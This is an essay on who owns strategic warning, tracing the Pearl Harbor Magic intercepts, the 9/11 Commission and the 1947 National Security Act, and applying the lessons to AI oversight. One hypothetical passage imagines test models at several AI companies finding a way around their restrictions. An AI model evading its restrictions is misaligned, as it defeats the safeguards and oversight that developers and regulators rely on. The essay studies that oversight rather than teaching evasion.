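# Who is responsible for warning of catastrophe: intelligence reforms after Pearl Harbor and 9/11, and what they suggest for AI

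## What it means to own a warning

In intelligence, warning means telling a government about a danger early enough for officials to act. Two surprise attacks led the United States to reorganise that work: Japan's attack on the naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, and al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Investigators of both disasters concluded that several agencies had held pieces of the warning and that nobody had clear responsibility for assembling them. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's short-lived forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, quotes a congressional committee's phrase about the "pitfalls of divided responsibility" after Pearl Harbor. The 9/11 Commission reached much the same conclusion in *How to Do It?* (2004), its chapter on reorganising the government, where it quoted an old comment on Pearl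 Harbor that surprise includes "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost".

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, argue that governments increasingly need early warning of what new technologies, including AI, will do once people use them. They also raise a difficulty that the older cases did not have, which is that a technology can overturn a country's plans without any attacker intending it, so there may be no enemy to watch.

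### Six steps from evidence to action

The Central Intelligence Group sorted the intelligence record of Pearl Harbor into collection, evaluation and dissemination. Using six steps instead of three makes it easier to identify where a warning stopped.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Events in the world: messages, movements, test results | Raw reports |
| Share | Reports that one organisation holds | The same reports in the hands of others who need them |
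| Join together | Reports from several organisations | One body of evidence about one threat |
| Judge | The combined evidence | An estimate of what may happen, how likely it is and how bad |
| Tell a decision-maker | The estimate | An official who has the warning and knows it |
| Act | The warning and a set of options | A changed plan, deployment, budget or rule |

Collectors can miss a threat because the other side hides it, or because they are talking to the wrong people. American embassy officers in Iran had no direct meetings until March 1978 with the religious leaders who, ten months later, helped drive out the Shah, the country's monarch and an American ally. In *Crisis and Intelligence*, a 1984 talk on two warning failures, Kitchens gives this as an important reason why Washington misread how well the clergy could organise. But people probably blame collection too readily. Grabo,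 a Pentagon warning analyst for thirty years, wrote in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that studies often traced failures to poor analysis instead. Sometimes bad analysis also caused the gap in collection, since commanders will not send aircraft to search an area if they have wrongly concluded that the enemy fleet is somewhere else.

Secrecy rules, legal barriers and habit stop reports from moving between organisations, as happened before both attacks. But sharing alone achieves little, because someone still has to read each report alongside the others. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on causes, compares the agencies before 2001 to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs while no attending physician looks after the patient.

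Judgement can go wrong even when the evidence is good. On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in South Vietnam. According to Kitchens, earlier intelligence had pointed to coordinated attacks on an unusual scale and identified many of the places later attacked. Analysts still expected the usual assaults on bases and outposts, mostly in the north. They also disagreed about the size of the enemy. The agencies in Washington counted about 600,000 people, while the embassy and the military command in Saigon counted 300,000, and they had not settled the dispute when the offensive began.

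A written warning can also fail to warn anyone effectively. Grabo's test is that the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the people warning him enough to act. Vague wording fails this test, and so does a compromise text that hides a dispute among analysts. In 1978 the American agencies tried to write a joint estimate on Iran, could not agree on its focus or substance, and never issued one.

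The last step has its own difficulty because earlier alarms change how people hear the next one. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) records that Israeli commanders rated war more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff had lost credibility over the May alarm, so he could no longer persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

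### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice of a developing threat early enough to change plans, budgets or policy. For example, a 1975 American intelligence estimate described the Shah's government as rigid and fragile, with no legitimate procedure for succession, and judged that a shock or sustained pressure would probably bring it down. The estimate gave no date, named no revolutionaries and did not predict the revolution that came.

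Tactical warning is notice of where and when a specific attack or event will happen and who will carry it out. A corporate intelligence team gave such warning before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its former leader, writing in The Cipher Brief in 2026, recalls that the team predicted the start of hostilities to within the correct twenty-four hours and that the company moved its people in time. Some writers define the term more narrowly. For Grabo, tactical warning comes only when the attack has begun or the forces are already in motion, as when Army radar detected Japanese aircraft about 130 miles from Oahu before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Warning that late is mainly useful to commanders on the spot.

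Strategic and tactical warning depend on each other. Officials who have taken a strategic warning seriously will pay for the collectors and defences that make a tactical warning possible and useful. Grabo notes that without a strategic warning, they may ignore or misread the tactical one when it arrives. In *Strategic Warning*, Jack Davis (2003), a scholar of analysis at the CIA, cited the stronger argument that a government that has prepared for a threat will limit the damage better, even without notice of the particular attack, than an unprepared government that gets notice. He compared the prepared government to a householder who cannot know which night the burglar will come but can still buy locks, lights and an alarm.

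An agency that moves its best people to long-range forecasting could neglect tactical warning, the kind that Haddick thinks was missing before Pearl Harbor and 9/11. In a 2012 column for Foreign Policy that Small Wars Journal also carried, he classed both attacks as tactical surprises, because Washington had known for years about Japan's ambitions and had known about al-Qaeda too. His examples of strategic surprise are Iran in 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Haddick also thinks that visible tactical warning can deter an attacker who is counting on surprise. That seems right for an enemy fleet, but it applies much less to a danger that nobody plans.

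Tactical warning relies on specific facts about a plot, while strategic warning, as Davis describes it, relies on inference and a general picture of the danger. Whoever gives a strategic warning is therefore asking officials to use up money and political goodwill on something that may never happen.

### The four parts of ownership

An office owns a warning if it has access to the evidence, the power to ask for more, a duty to warn, and a route to someone who can act. Most of this follows from the 9/11 Commission's account of what was missing in 2001. The Commission found no one who could draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks across agencies, track progress, and quickly bring obstacles to someone who could resolve them. The duty to warn appears in its remedy, a national centre whose listed tasks include providing warning. The Commission also feared that such a centre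 might end up with "great nominal authority and little real power".

Suppose a government opens an office for AI incidents. By law, every large AI company must send the office its safety test results, and the office can demand further records and must report any serious danger. In March, two companies separately report that models they were testing found the same unexpected way around their restrictions. The office's staff notice the match, demand records from a third company, and find the same method there. They conclude that a more capable model could use it outside the laboratory, and they write a clear warning. Under the office's founding statute, its reports go to the department's director of research, who has no authority over companies. The director files the warning with the material for next year's research plan, and the next models go on sale in June.

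Everyone in that office did the job well. The office had access, the power to ask and a duty to warn, but it failed because it had no route for delivering its warning. Lacking any of the other three would have stopped the warning sooner. Without a duty to warn, the staff might have noted the coincidence and waited for someone to ask about it. Without the power to demand records, they would have had two odd results and no way to learn whether a third company had seen the same thing. If only one of the companies had been required to report, the staff would have had no match to notice.

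### What ownership can and cannot fix

People use the phrase "intelligence failure" for three different situations. In one, nobody had the evidence. In another, several organisations had parts of it, but nobody put them together. In the third, someone gave the warning, but the people who received it did not act.

Ownership directly fixes only the failure to join evidence, because that failure comes from a missing job, which a government can create and assign. Where nobody has the evidence, an owner can ask collectors to look for it, which helps if anyone has thought of the threat. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, separates "situational" surprises, which people had considered but thought improbable, from "fundamental" ones, which nobody had considered possible. An owner can act on situational surprises, but the power to ask for more evidence seems unlikely to help with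 a danger that no one can yet describe.

Few disasters may result from missing evidence alone. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, adopts Betts's proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. But investigators find those signals afterwards, when they know what to search for. The 9/11 Commission began with the same caution, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter that it is much easier to sort relevant from irrelevant signals after the event.

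Real cases also mix the three. In Iran, the embassy knew too little about the opposition. The agencies disagreed over what they did know. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency watched the loyalty of the Shah's security forces, while the State Department's analysts gave more weight to popular anger and the economy. Senior officials believed the Shah would stay in power and did not ask whether he might fall. A single owner of the warning could have forced the agencies' dispute into the open. It is much less clear that this owner could have changed the minds of officials whose whole policy depended on the Shah.

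### The argument that policy fails more often than intelligence

Many writers on surprise think that it usually follows an unheeded warning. Betts made the best-known version of this argument. In the passage that Kitchens quotes, he says that collectors of raw information seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and the decision-makers who read the product make them most often. Betts argued that leaders dismiss correct estimates because of their own preconceptions and because they have little time to reflect.

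Davis applied a similar analysis to 9/11. On the public record, he wrote, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of a major attack, and officials received and believed it, but matching protective measures did not follow. An article in The Cipher Brief describes the same pattern in Ukraine in 2022, when American agencies publicly predicted the invasion but governments imposed their heaviest sanctions only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The article attributes the pattern to incentives. An official who acts on a false alarm faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is shared by many people.

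The argument is strong, but its short form, "policy failure, not intelligence failure", claims too much. Davis's account depends heavily on what "believed" means. The 9/11 Commission accepted that two presidents and their advisers understood that Osama bin Laden was dangerous, but doubted that they grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill or how soon. It also noted that the agencies produced no national estimate on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks, although one might have forced a decision about how serious the threat was. Some of what looks like policymakers' failure to act was therefore the agencies' failure to tell them how serious the threat was. Betts himself called intelligence failure "inseparable from policy failure", which is not the same as blaming policy.

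Davis had worked for the CIA since 1956, and the Cipher Brief article was written by someone who spent nearly three decades in intelligence. Both know the record well, but they also have an obvious reason to prefer this reading of it. Grabo also worked in intelligence but didn't share that reading, writing that the producers and the users of intelligence both needed educating. People disagree in the same way about recent cases. The Cipher Brief article lists Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 among the warnings that leaders failed to use, while the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *No End to National Security Surprises* faults the intelligence services, the army and the politicians alike.

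Another weakness is that the evidence comes almost entirely from disasters. Nobody keeps a comparable list of the warnings that leaders rightly ignored. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. His forecasting record was excellent but useless on the two occasions that mattered, and so Grabo holds that officials should hear about some dangers even when the probability is low. She thought that a judgement in early December 1941 that Japan had a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet.

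If Betts is even roughly right, a reform that only rearranges collectors and analysts does not fix the most common failure. Kitchens called it illusory to think that reorganisation would prevent another Tet or another Iran. The Pearl Harbor committee, which wanted responsibility centralised, conceded that no system could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination. Ownership is still worthwhile because it closes off one way of failing. But these views suggest that the office's route to someone who can act deserves at least as much design work as its access to evidence, which tends to get the attention after a disaster.

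Some proposals focus on the officials who receive warnings. Davis wanted policy officials to take part at every stage, from choosing which threats to study to deciding which signs to monitor, so that they would recognise their own thinking in the warning. He offered Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers prepare assessments together, as a rough and perhaps romanticised model. The danger is that officials bend the analysis to suit the policy, and Davis cited Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as examples. An article in The Cipher Brief instead proposes making one person, by title, responsible for turning warnings into preventive action, and having senior leaders defend subordinates who act sensibly on an alarm that proves false. This person would be a second owner of the warning, with power over the response, while the first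 has command of the evidence.

Either arrangement needs a record of who received what. The Pearl Harbor committee could not be certain which officials had seen which decoded Japanese messages, because there was apparently no system for initialling them.

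## Sharing intelligence: how decoded messages were divided before Pearl Harbor

By the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, including those encrypted with Purple, the machine cipher Tokyo used for its most important ones. The decoded messages, code-named Magic, were Washington's best evidence about Japanese policy. The Army and the Navy produced them together. How the two services divided the work, and how few people they let read the results, explains a good part of the surprise at Pearl Harbor, though probably not all of it.

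### From the listening station to the reader

An Army or Navy listening station that intercepted an instruction from Tokyo to the Japanese consulate in Honolulu had to send the cipher text to Washington for decoding, unless it was the Navy's station in the Philippines. In October 1940 the services rejected teletype lines as too expensive and kept using radio, airmail, ordinary mail and couriers. A few mainland stations had teletype by the last weeks before the attack, according to Station HYPO (2025), a website on naval codebreaking, but Army intercepts were still arriving by post after 7 December.

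The Army and Navy both wanted to decode diplomatic messages. Foreign armies used weak transmitters that American stations could barely hear, so without diplomatic messages the Army's codebreakers would have had little to do. Benson (1997), in *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II*, describes the negotiations through 1940. Navy officers wanted to divide the work by country, but the Army's chief signal officer would not accept this. By the end of the year, they had agreed that the Army would take Japanese diplomatic messages with even dates and the Navy would take those with odd dates. Because a message might leave Tokyo on one date and reach the codebreakers on another, they amended the agreement to use the date in the Japanese sender's own numbering.

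The rule was fair to both services but took no account of what the messages were about, so an instruction from Tokyo and its follow-up a few weeks later could easily go to different offices.

The message then had to be translated, which often meant a wait. William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, explained the delays in an essay available on the online archive ibiblio, *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* A few dozen people in Washington had to keep up with hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Japanese code clerks, and only a handful of the Washington staff could translate Japanese. Sometimes they couldn't solve a new key until they had collected enough messages that used it. They gave no special priority to messages to and from Honolulu.

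On the Army side, Lieutenant Colonel Rufus Bratton read every finished translation and delivered the batch by hand each day to General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence; General George Marshall, the chief of staff; Henry Stimson, the secretary of war; and a very few war planners. Lieutenant Commander A. D. Kramer did similar work for the Navy. Under a January 1941 agreement, the services accounted for each copy. Bratton kept a file, and the extra copies were sent to be destroyed. Benson found no written analyses of Magic and no special reports, so each reader had to go through the intercepts, or perhaps a summary, and draw his own conclusions. Anyone who wanted to compare a December message with one from October would have had to rely on memory or ask the officer who delivered it.

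Bratton and Kramer, the couriers, saw all the messages, so they were best placed to compare them. But the Army had given nobody the job of writing down what the messages meant as a whole.

Secrecy kept the decoded messages from people who needed them. Bratton's superior, who ran the Army's intelligence branch, could not see Magic. The FBI was responsible for catching spies, but it never received a February 1941 message setting out what Japan wanted its agents in America to find out. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), the main congressional inquiry, complained that officials had valued the secret of the broken codes above the information in the messages. That criticism seems fair, though the secret was very valuable. In a 1944 letter that Friedman reprints, Marshall described how American agents searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without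 telling the military. Japan responded by changing its military attaché code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one.

The State Department received both Magic and reports from Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo. In January 1941 Grew passed on a report that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor by surprise if trouble came with the United States. The Navy gave this report to the Pacific commander in a memorandum of 1 February, which ibiblio's *Index of Exhibits* lists among the committee's exhibits. In November Grew warned that war might come with "dramatic and dangerous suddenness". No office had the job of reading his dispatches alongside Magic and the Navy's radio reports. For that reason the political scientist Amy Zegart, in a Hoover Institution video, calls Pearl Harbor a failure of coordination.

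### The Navy's quarrel over who judged intentions

Commander Arthur McCollum, who ran the Far Eastern section of the Office of Naval Intelligence, was responsible for working out what the intercepts meant. But the War Plans Division, under Admiral R. K. Turner, claimed the final say over analysis and got it. In Benson's view, Turner then proved incapable of doing the analysis. Much of the testimony against Turner came from intelligence officers who had lost the argument to him, so it deserves some caution. But the committee, which had no such grievance, also found relations between the two offices "wholly unsatisfactory" and thought War Plans overzealous in guarding its powers.

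War Plans wrote the dispatches to the fleets but didn't keep McCollum or the director of Naval Intelligence, Admiral Theodore Wilkinson, properly informed of their contents. As a result, the officers who best understood the evidence didn't know what War Plans had told the commanders.

Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, raised this problem ten months before the attack. In February 1941 he wrote to Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations. If there was any doubt whether Naval Intelligence or Operations had the duty to keep him informed, he asked Stark to "kindly fix that responsibility." Stark answered that Naval Intelligence knew its duty. But the Naval History and Heritage Command concludes that after July 1941 Washington, as a matter of policy, sent Kimmel nothing directly from Magic. Stark and Turner both told the committee they "thought"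 he was getting it, but neither had checked in more than six months.

### Two commanders in Hawaii

Commanders in Hawaii knew of the danger of an air attack. Kimmel mentioned it in February 1941, and in March the Army and Navy air commanders wrote a joint estimate that included the possibility of a raid on the fleet with no prior warning from American intelligence.

Defending against such a raid required both services. The Army, under General Walter Short, had to protect the ships in harbour with radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters. The Navy had taken over long-range air reconnaissance early in 1941, so Short depended on naval aircraft for early warning. His fighters were on four hours' notice, and much of his ammunition was kept some distance from the guns.

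On 27 November Washington sent each commander a warning that Japan might attack at any moment. *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a Department of Defense review that followed appeals from the commanders' families, describes how differently the two men interpreted their warnings.

| | Kimmel (Navy) | Short (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| The order | Carry out a "defensive deployment" under the war plan | Undertake reconnaissance and other measures, without alarming civilians or disclosing intent |
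| How he read it | Continue the existing patrols | A mistake in wording, since the Navy now did reconnaissance |
| What he did | Patrolled around Wake and Midway islands and hunted submarines near the harbour; kept the fleet in port, bows toward the exit | Guarded against sabotage |
| What he assumed | The Army would alert its radar, guns and fighters | The Navy was flying long-range patrols |
| Response from Washington | Nobody objected | Nobody noticed that his reply left out reconnaissance |

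The two men got on well, but neither asked the other, because each thought it improper to inquire into the other's business. Both expected Japan to attack in the western Pacific. So did Washington, whose warnings had named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo. The National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018) quotes a naval radio report from the same day that placed all the known carriers of Japan's main fleets in home waters.

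Kimmel and Short seem to have counted on tactical warning from Washington if Hawaii became a target, but officials in Washington thought the strategic warning they had already sent would be enough to put the two commanders on guard.

More information arrived in the next ten days, but it was not widely shared. On 2 December Kimmel learned that naval intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, and he did not tell Short. He also did not tell him that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. Short later said the code burning was "the one thing that would have affected me more than any other matter". But his own assistant intelligence officer had learned of it on about 3 December, and witnesses disagreed over whether that officer told him. On the evening of 6 December the same assistant brought Short the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked about aircraft,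 searchlights and ships in Honolulu. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the assistant was "too intelligence conscious".

The attack did little to improve how the Army and Navy shared information. Army radar operators tracked the departing planes north, toward the carriers, but Kimmel did not hear of it for two days.

### The message that divided the harbour into zones

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo told its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report the types and positions of the ships in each. This "bomb plot" message, as it was later called, was in a consular cipher, and the Army had to decode it because the calendar rule gave the Army messages with even dates. The Army had people in Hawaii who could copy such messages but nobody there who could read them, and flights to the mainland were infrequent. The English text was ready in Washington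 on 9 October, fifteen days after the message was sent.

Wilkinson read the message. Papers Past's *Pearl Harbour*, a newspaper report of his testimony in December 1945, records that he discussed it with his section. They took it as another example of Japanese attention to detail. That was a reasonable reading of a single message, because the Japanese were also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. No senior officer in Washington seems to have seen more in the message.

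On 15 November Tokyo sent a follow-up saying that relations with the United States were critical. It told the consul to report on ships in harbour at irregular times, but at least twice a week, and to take extra care over secrecy. Because the date was odd, the message would have gone to the Navy. The translation was ready on 3 December, the day Washington learned that Japanese diplomats had orders to destroy their codes. An analyst who saw both harbour messages and the order to destroy codes together would have had a much better reason to worry about Hawaii than Wilkinson had in October. Another message, in which Tokyo asked for the first time about the fleet's defences, had still not been translated when the attack came.

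None of this reached Kimmel or Short, for several reasons. The Army distrusted its own codes and sent no intercepted messages to field commanders. Miles believed that the Navy would pass anything important to Short, but the Navy had stopped sending Magic to Hawaii. Officials also feared that spies on Oahu, where thousands of Japanese nationals lived, would discover that the Americans had broken the codes. Friedman accepted that this fear was sincere but thought the risk of transmitting the messages was exaggerated. He judged that both services' ciphers could have safely carried every important Magic message to Hawaii.

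The message's meaning is less certain. Wilkinson came to believe it was a bombing plan. The committee declined to conclude this, and the Central Intelligence Group noted that Japanese officers questioned after the war did not list the harbour reports among the information their attacking force had used. The message might have drawn Kimmel's attention to the right place for partly the wrong reason, but he would still have learned from it that Tokyo had a particular interest in his base.

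### What the committee found

The joint committee, which had five members from each house of Congress, followed seven earlier inquiries. According to the National Security Agency's history of the investigations, the committee's hearings began in November 1945, and the government released the Magic translations to it. The committee reported in July 1946.

It placed "ultimate and direct responsibility" for the failure to meet the attack on the Army and Navy commands in Hawaii, which had known enough to be on alert. It also found that the intelligence and war planning staffs in Washington had failed to think properly about the harbour messages and should have sent them on. On intelligence, it mainly recommended merging the Army and Navy intelligence agencies completely, staffing them with officers suited to the work and keeping those officers in post for long periods. Until then both services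 had treated intelligence as just another tour of duty.

The committee also listed 25 principles, some of them more useful than the merger. It advised officials who were unsure whether an outpost should have a piece of information to send it. They should also send their best estimate of what it meant, since the Navy Department had assumed that Kimmel would understand the code burning. The committee also advised officials who gave orders to check what people had done in response.

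These would have helped more directly with the bomb plot message. It reached the head of Naval Intelligence, but he underestimated it, and a merged agency could have made the same mistake. A merger would have been more likely to help with the follow-up, because one group of analysts would have seen both messages. It would have done little to improve communication between Kimmel and Short, who were already allowed to talk to each other. Congress later created the CIA, partly in response to Pearl Harbor, but left the services' intelligence staffs separate.

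The Defense Department's review in 1995 spread responsibility more widely than the committee had, though it still held both commanders accountable.

### Signals, noise and the missing target

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the most influential explanation of why the attack came as a surprise. It distinguishes signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or conflicting information around them. As a Hoover Institution essay summarises her argument, noise obscured the evidence of an attack, earlier false alarms had dulled officials' reactions, and secrecy and bureaucratic barriers stopped analysts from piecing together the information they had.

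Noise in this sense can be true. Reports that Japan would strike in Southeast Asia were correct, and Japan attacked the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii. Those reports were noise only to someone trying to protect Pearl Harbor.

Her account supports the case for bringing evidence together, but it also shows that an office that received everything in 1941 would have received all the noise too, including the reports about Panama and Manila. Its staff would have needed some reason to pick out the three or four messages about Honolulu.

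Other writers object that the intercepts contained no decisive signal. Benson concluded that no Magic or naval intercept available to the Americans directly identified Hawaii as the target. Friedman pointed out that the British had a Purple machine from January 1941, skilled translators, and access to other Japanese diplomatic ciphers, yet he saw no sign that they had found warning of an attack on Hawaii in the messages. American forces in the Philippines also had a Purple machine, and Japanese planes still caught their aircraft on the ground hours after the news from Pearl Harbor. Friedman was arguing against people who accused President Roosevelt of a conspiracy, and his British comparison relies on an absence of evidence. Still, it is hard to see how reorganising the American services would have revealed something that a separate organisation with much of the same material apparently missed.

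General Charles Willoughby, the intelligence chief in the Philippines, disagreed. He swore in 1945 that a competent officer who had seen the sequence of messages from 14 November would "instantly" have identified Pearl Harbor as the target. But by then he knew what the target had been, so he had the hindsight that Wohlstetter warned about.

Neither side of this argument fully accounts for the damage done by the shared assumption that Japan would not dare attack Hawaii. Two writers argued in War on the Rocks that some American decision-makers underestimated what Japan's forces could do. This misjudgment caused some of the poor distribution of intelligence, because it affected who got the means to detect an attack. The Army had brought its two or three codebreakers home from Honolulu because they seemed more useful in Washington, and the Navy sent a Purple machine to the Philippines because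 it thought the enemy might cut off those islands.

### The comparison with Midway

In June 1942 the Japanese navy tried to surprise the Americans again, this time at Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific. Station Hypo, the US Navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, warned of the attack, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the fleet, had forces waiting. *The Battle of Midway* (Station HYPO, 2025) recounts that the unit's staff could read only a small portion of the messages in JN-25, the main Japanese naval code, but by the spring they were issuing daily assessments of Japanese positions and intentions. They reconstructed the grid on Japanese maps and worked out that "AF", the target, was Midway. Marshall wrote afterwards that without the decoded messages the American forces would almost certainly have been some 3,000 miles out of place.

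In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl uses such comparisons to challenge the view that governments prevent surprise attacks by being more imaginative or connecting scattered clues. He thinks they need precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers who will listen to it. Midway is good evidence for this view because the organisation of codebreaking had changed so little since Pearl Harbor. The Army and Navy still ran separate codebreaking services, and Benson dates their move toward full cooperation to 1944.

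Kimmel might have acted before Pearl Harbor if his warning had been as good as the one Nimitz received before Midway. Nimitz's warning named the target, while Kimmel's named other places. Nimitz was also already at war, so nobody was telling him to avoid alarming civilians. These differences complicate Dahl's finding, as summarised by a reviewer for Air University, that analysts had the information and presented it in both cases, and that the main difference lay in the commanders.

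The biggest change was in what the codebreakers could read. In 1941 Washington had given priority to diplomatic messages over military ones, and diplomatic messages did not normally contain the navy's attack plans. By 1942 Hypo was reading parts of the naval code that the attackers used. The warning also had a much shorter route. Naval codebreakers at Pearl Harbor gave their conclusions to a naval commander in the same place, while the bomb plot message would have had to get through two services, a quarrel in the Navy Department and a ban on sending Magic to Hawaii. Midway is therefore weak evidence that divided responsibility does no harm, because one part of the divided system had the evidence, the job of explaining it and a direct route to the person who could act.

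A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly accepts that Pearl Harbor and Midway support Dahl's argument but finds his treatment of nine other surprise attacks cursory. His recommendation would also leave a commander who lacks precise intelligence waiting for it. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, thinks that Kimmel and Short did this, and argues that military plans should start from ambiguous warning instead. For Kimmel, that would have meant a partial defence. He had too few aircraft to search in every direction for long, but the Department of Defense review points out that he also had cruisers and destroyers that could have kept watch at sea, which he left out of the search.

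## Central evaluation: the National Security Act of 1947 and the CIA

President Harry Truman had already had a small central intelligence office for six months when the Pearl Harbor committee called for central responsibility in July 1946. The office was based on an earlier plan by staff officers of the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the wartime intelligence chiefs met to agree on estimates. The officers' main complaint was about the Joint Intelligence Committee.

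Ludwell Montague, the senior Army officer on that staff, later wrote an internal history for the CIA, *General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence*. According to Montague (1971), the committee had six members and a chairman with no power over them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who received its papers, disliked seeing disagreement, so members looked for wording that covered both sides of a dispute, and their estimates became vague on the points that mattered most. In late 1944 the staff proposed an independent chairman, appointed by the president, who would hear the arguments and decide what the estimate said. Anyone who still disagreed could explain why in a footnote.

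William Donovan, who ran the wartime spy service, wanted a director who would answer only to the president, see all the government's intelligence and need nobody's agreement. The armed services' intelligence chiefs were furious. Montague drafted a compromise. According to the State Department's history of the period, the secretaries of State, War and the Navy and the president's military chief of staff would supervise a central agency, and the departments' intelligence chiefs would advise its director.

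In September 1945 Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker, gave Navy Secretary James Forrestal a report on whether to merge the armed services. Eberstadt advised against a merger and proposed coordinating the services through new bodies, including a national security council and a central intelligence agency. That autumn a War Department committee under Robert Lovett also recommended a central agency. According to the committee's report, the heads of Naval Intelligence and the FBI declined to appear before it. The committee wanted the agency to have its own budget, but the three secretaries chose to fund it from their departments instead, according to a later note in the CIA's collection of the papers.

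President Truman's directive of 22 January 1946, *Harry S. Truman to the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy*, followed the secretaries' proposal. They were to lend people and facilities to form the Central Intelligence Group, whose director would sit on the supervising authority without a vote. In July the authority told him to coordinate all the government's foreign intelligence and to run its organised spying abroad. *Central Intelligence* (Warner, 2001) calls this perhaps the most expansive charter any director ever received, though the group still had no appropriation of its own.

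### What the Act gave and what it withheld

Truman wanted to unify the armed services, and the White House kept the intelligence part of the bill short so that it would not endanger the rest. Warner recounts that this nearly backfired, because members of Congress noticed its brevity and debated almost every word. The National Security Act, which became law on 26 July 1947, created the National Security Council, a secretary of defense and the CIA. Section 102 set out the CIA's duties.

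| Duty | What the CIA had to do | Who kept control |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Advise the National Security Council on the departments' intelligence work and recommend ways to coordinate it | The council decided whether to accept the advice |
| Correlate and evaluate | Combine and judge intelligence on national security, and provide for its distribution within the government | The departments went on collecting, evaluating and distributing their own |
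| Common services | Do work for all the agencies that was more efficient in one place | The council chose the work |
| Other functions | Perform other intelligence tasks affecting national security | The council assigned them |

The second duty was the response to Pearl Harbor, but the director could not tell the Army what to collect, move a naval analyst to another subject, or cut a department's budget to fund something more urgent. The first four directors were all military officers, but they had no command over the armed services while serving as director. Directors had no formal say in the other agencies' budgets until the early 1970s, and Congress did not create a separate head for the whole intelligence system until 2004.

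The Act came closer to providing a route than any of the other three parts of ownership. The director reported to the National Security Council, which included the president and his main advisers. He had access to the departments' intelligence, but only as far as the council recommended and the president approved. The FBI did not have to give him essential information unless he asked for it in writing.

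The director's power to ask for more intelligence was weaker. The council's first intelligence directive, in December 1947, told the departments to supply what he requested "within the limits of their capabilities", which gave a reluctant departmental intelligence chief plenty of room to refuse. Section 102 only implied a duty to warn. It never mentions warning, and an agency could correlate, evaluate and distribute a great deal of intelligence without telling anyone to expect an attack.

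The same directive also complicated the process of getting intelligence to the council, because anything the director sent needed the departments' official concurrence or "an agreed statement of substantial dissent". When the agencies disagreed, they had to agree on how to describe the disagreement.

### Why the centre was weak

Zegart's *Flawed by Design* argues that the CIA was handicapped from the start because rival departments had the expertise, staying power and motive to sabotage an effective competitor. American politics made this easier, since frequent elections and the separation of powers limit what a president can impose, and Congress gains little from building a good foreign policy system.

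The fight over Donovan's plan and the refusal to appear before Lovett's committee both fit this account. But elected leaders also had doubts about a strong centre. Immerman (2011) writes that Truman, Secretary of State James Byrnes and Forrestal all saw the value of coordination but wanted the coordinating body to be weak. Byrnes and Forrestal ran two of the departments that stood to lose, so Zegart can explain their preference more easily than Truman's. Warner adds that the Act made concessions to an old American distrust of large military establishments and centralised power, which is why the CIA got no police powers. He also thinks that dispersed intelligence reassures Congress that one adviser cannot monopolise what the president hears.

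The departments also had real needs. A fleet commander has to know about minefields and harbour depths that would never interest the president. Montague's colleagues, who wanted a powerful chairman, still assumed every department concerned with security would keep its own intelligence service.

These replies explain the separate services and the ban on police powers fairly well, but they do much less to explain how the departments treated the CIA's estimates. Montague asked the departments to send full-time representatives to help write estimates, but Admiral Thomas Inglis, the head of Naval Intelligence, insisted on part-time "messenger boys". This served no obvious operational need of the Navy. Montague is hardly neutral, since Inglis frustrated him, but he also blames his own side. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the second director, had antagonised the departments by trying to build an agency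 that could do without them.

The resulting process for writing estimates was very poor. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates sent its draft by courier to the departments, whose analysts returned usually scornful comments after long delays. The office accepted as many as it liked and sent the new version separately to each intelligence chief, who might raise a new objection. The director never saw the text before it was printed, and the agencies' analysts had no regular meetings about drafts until July 1948.

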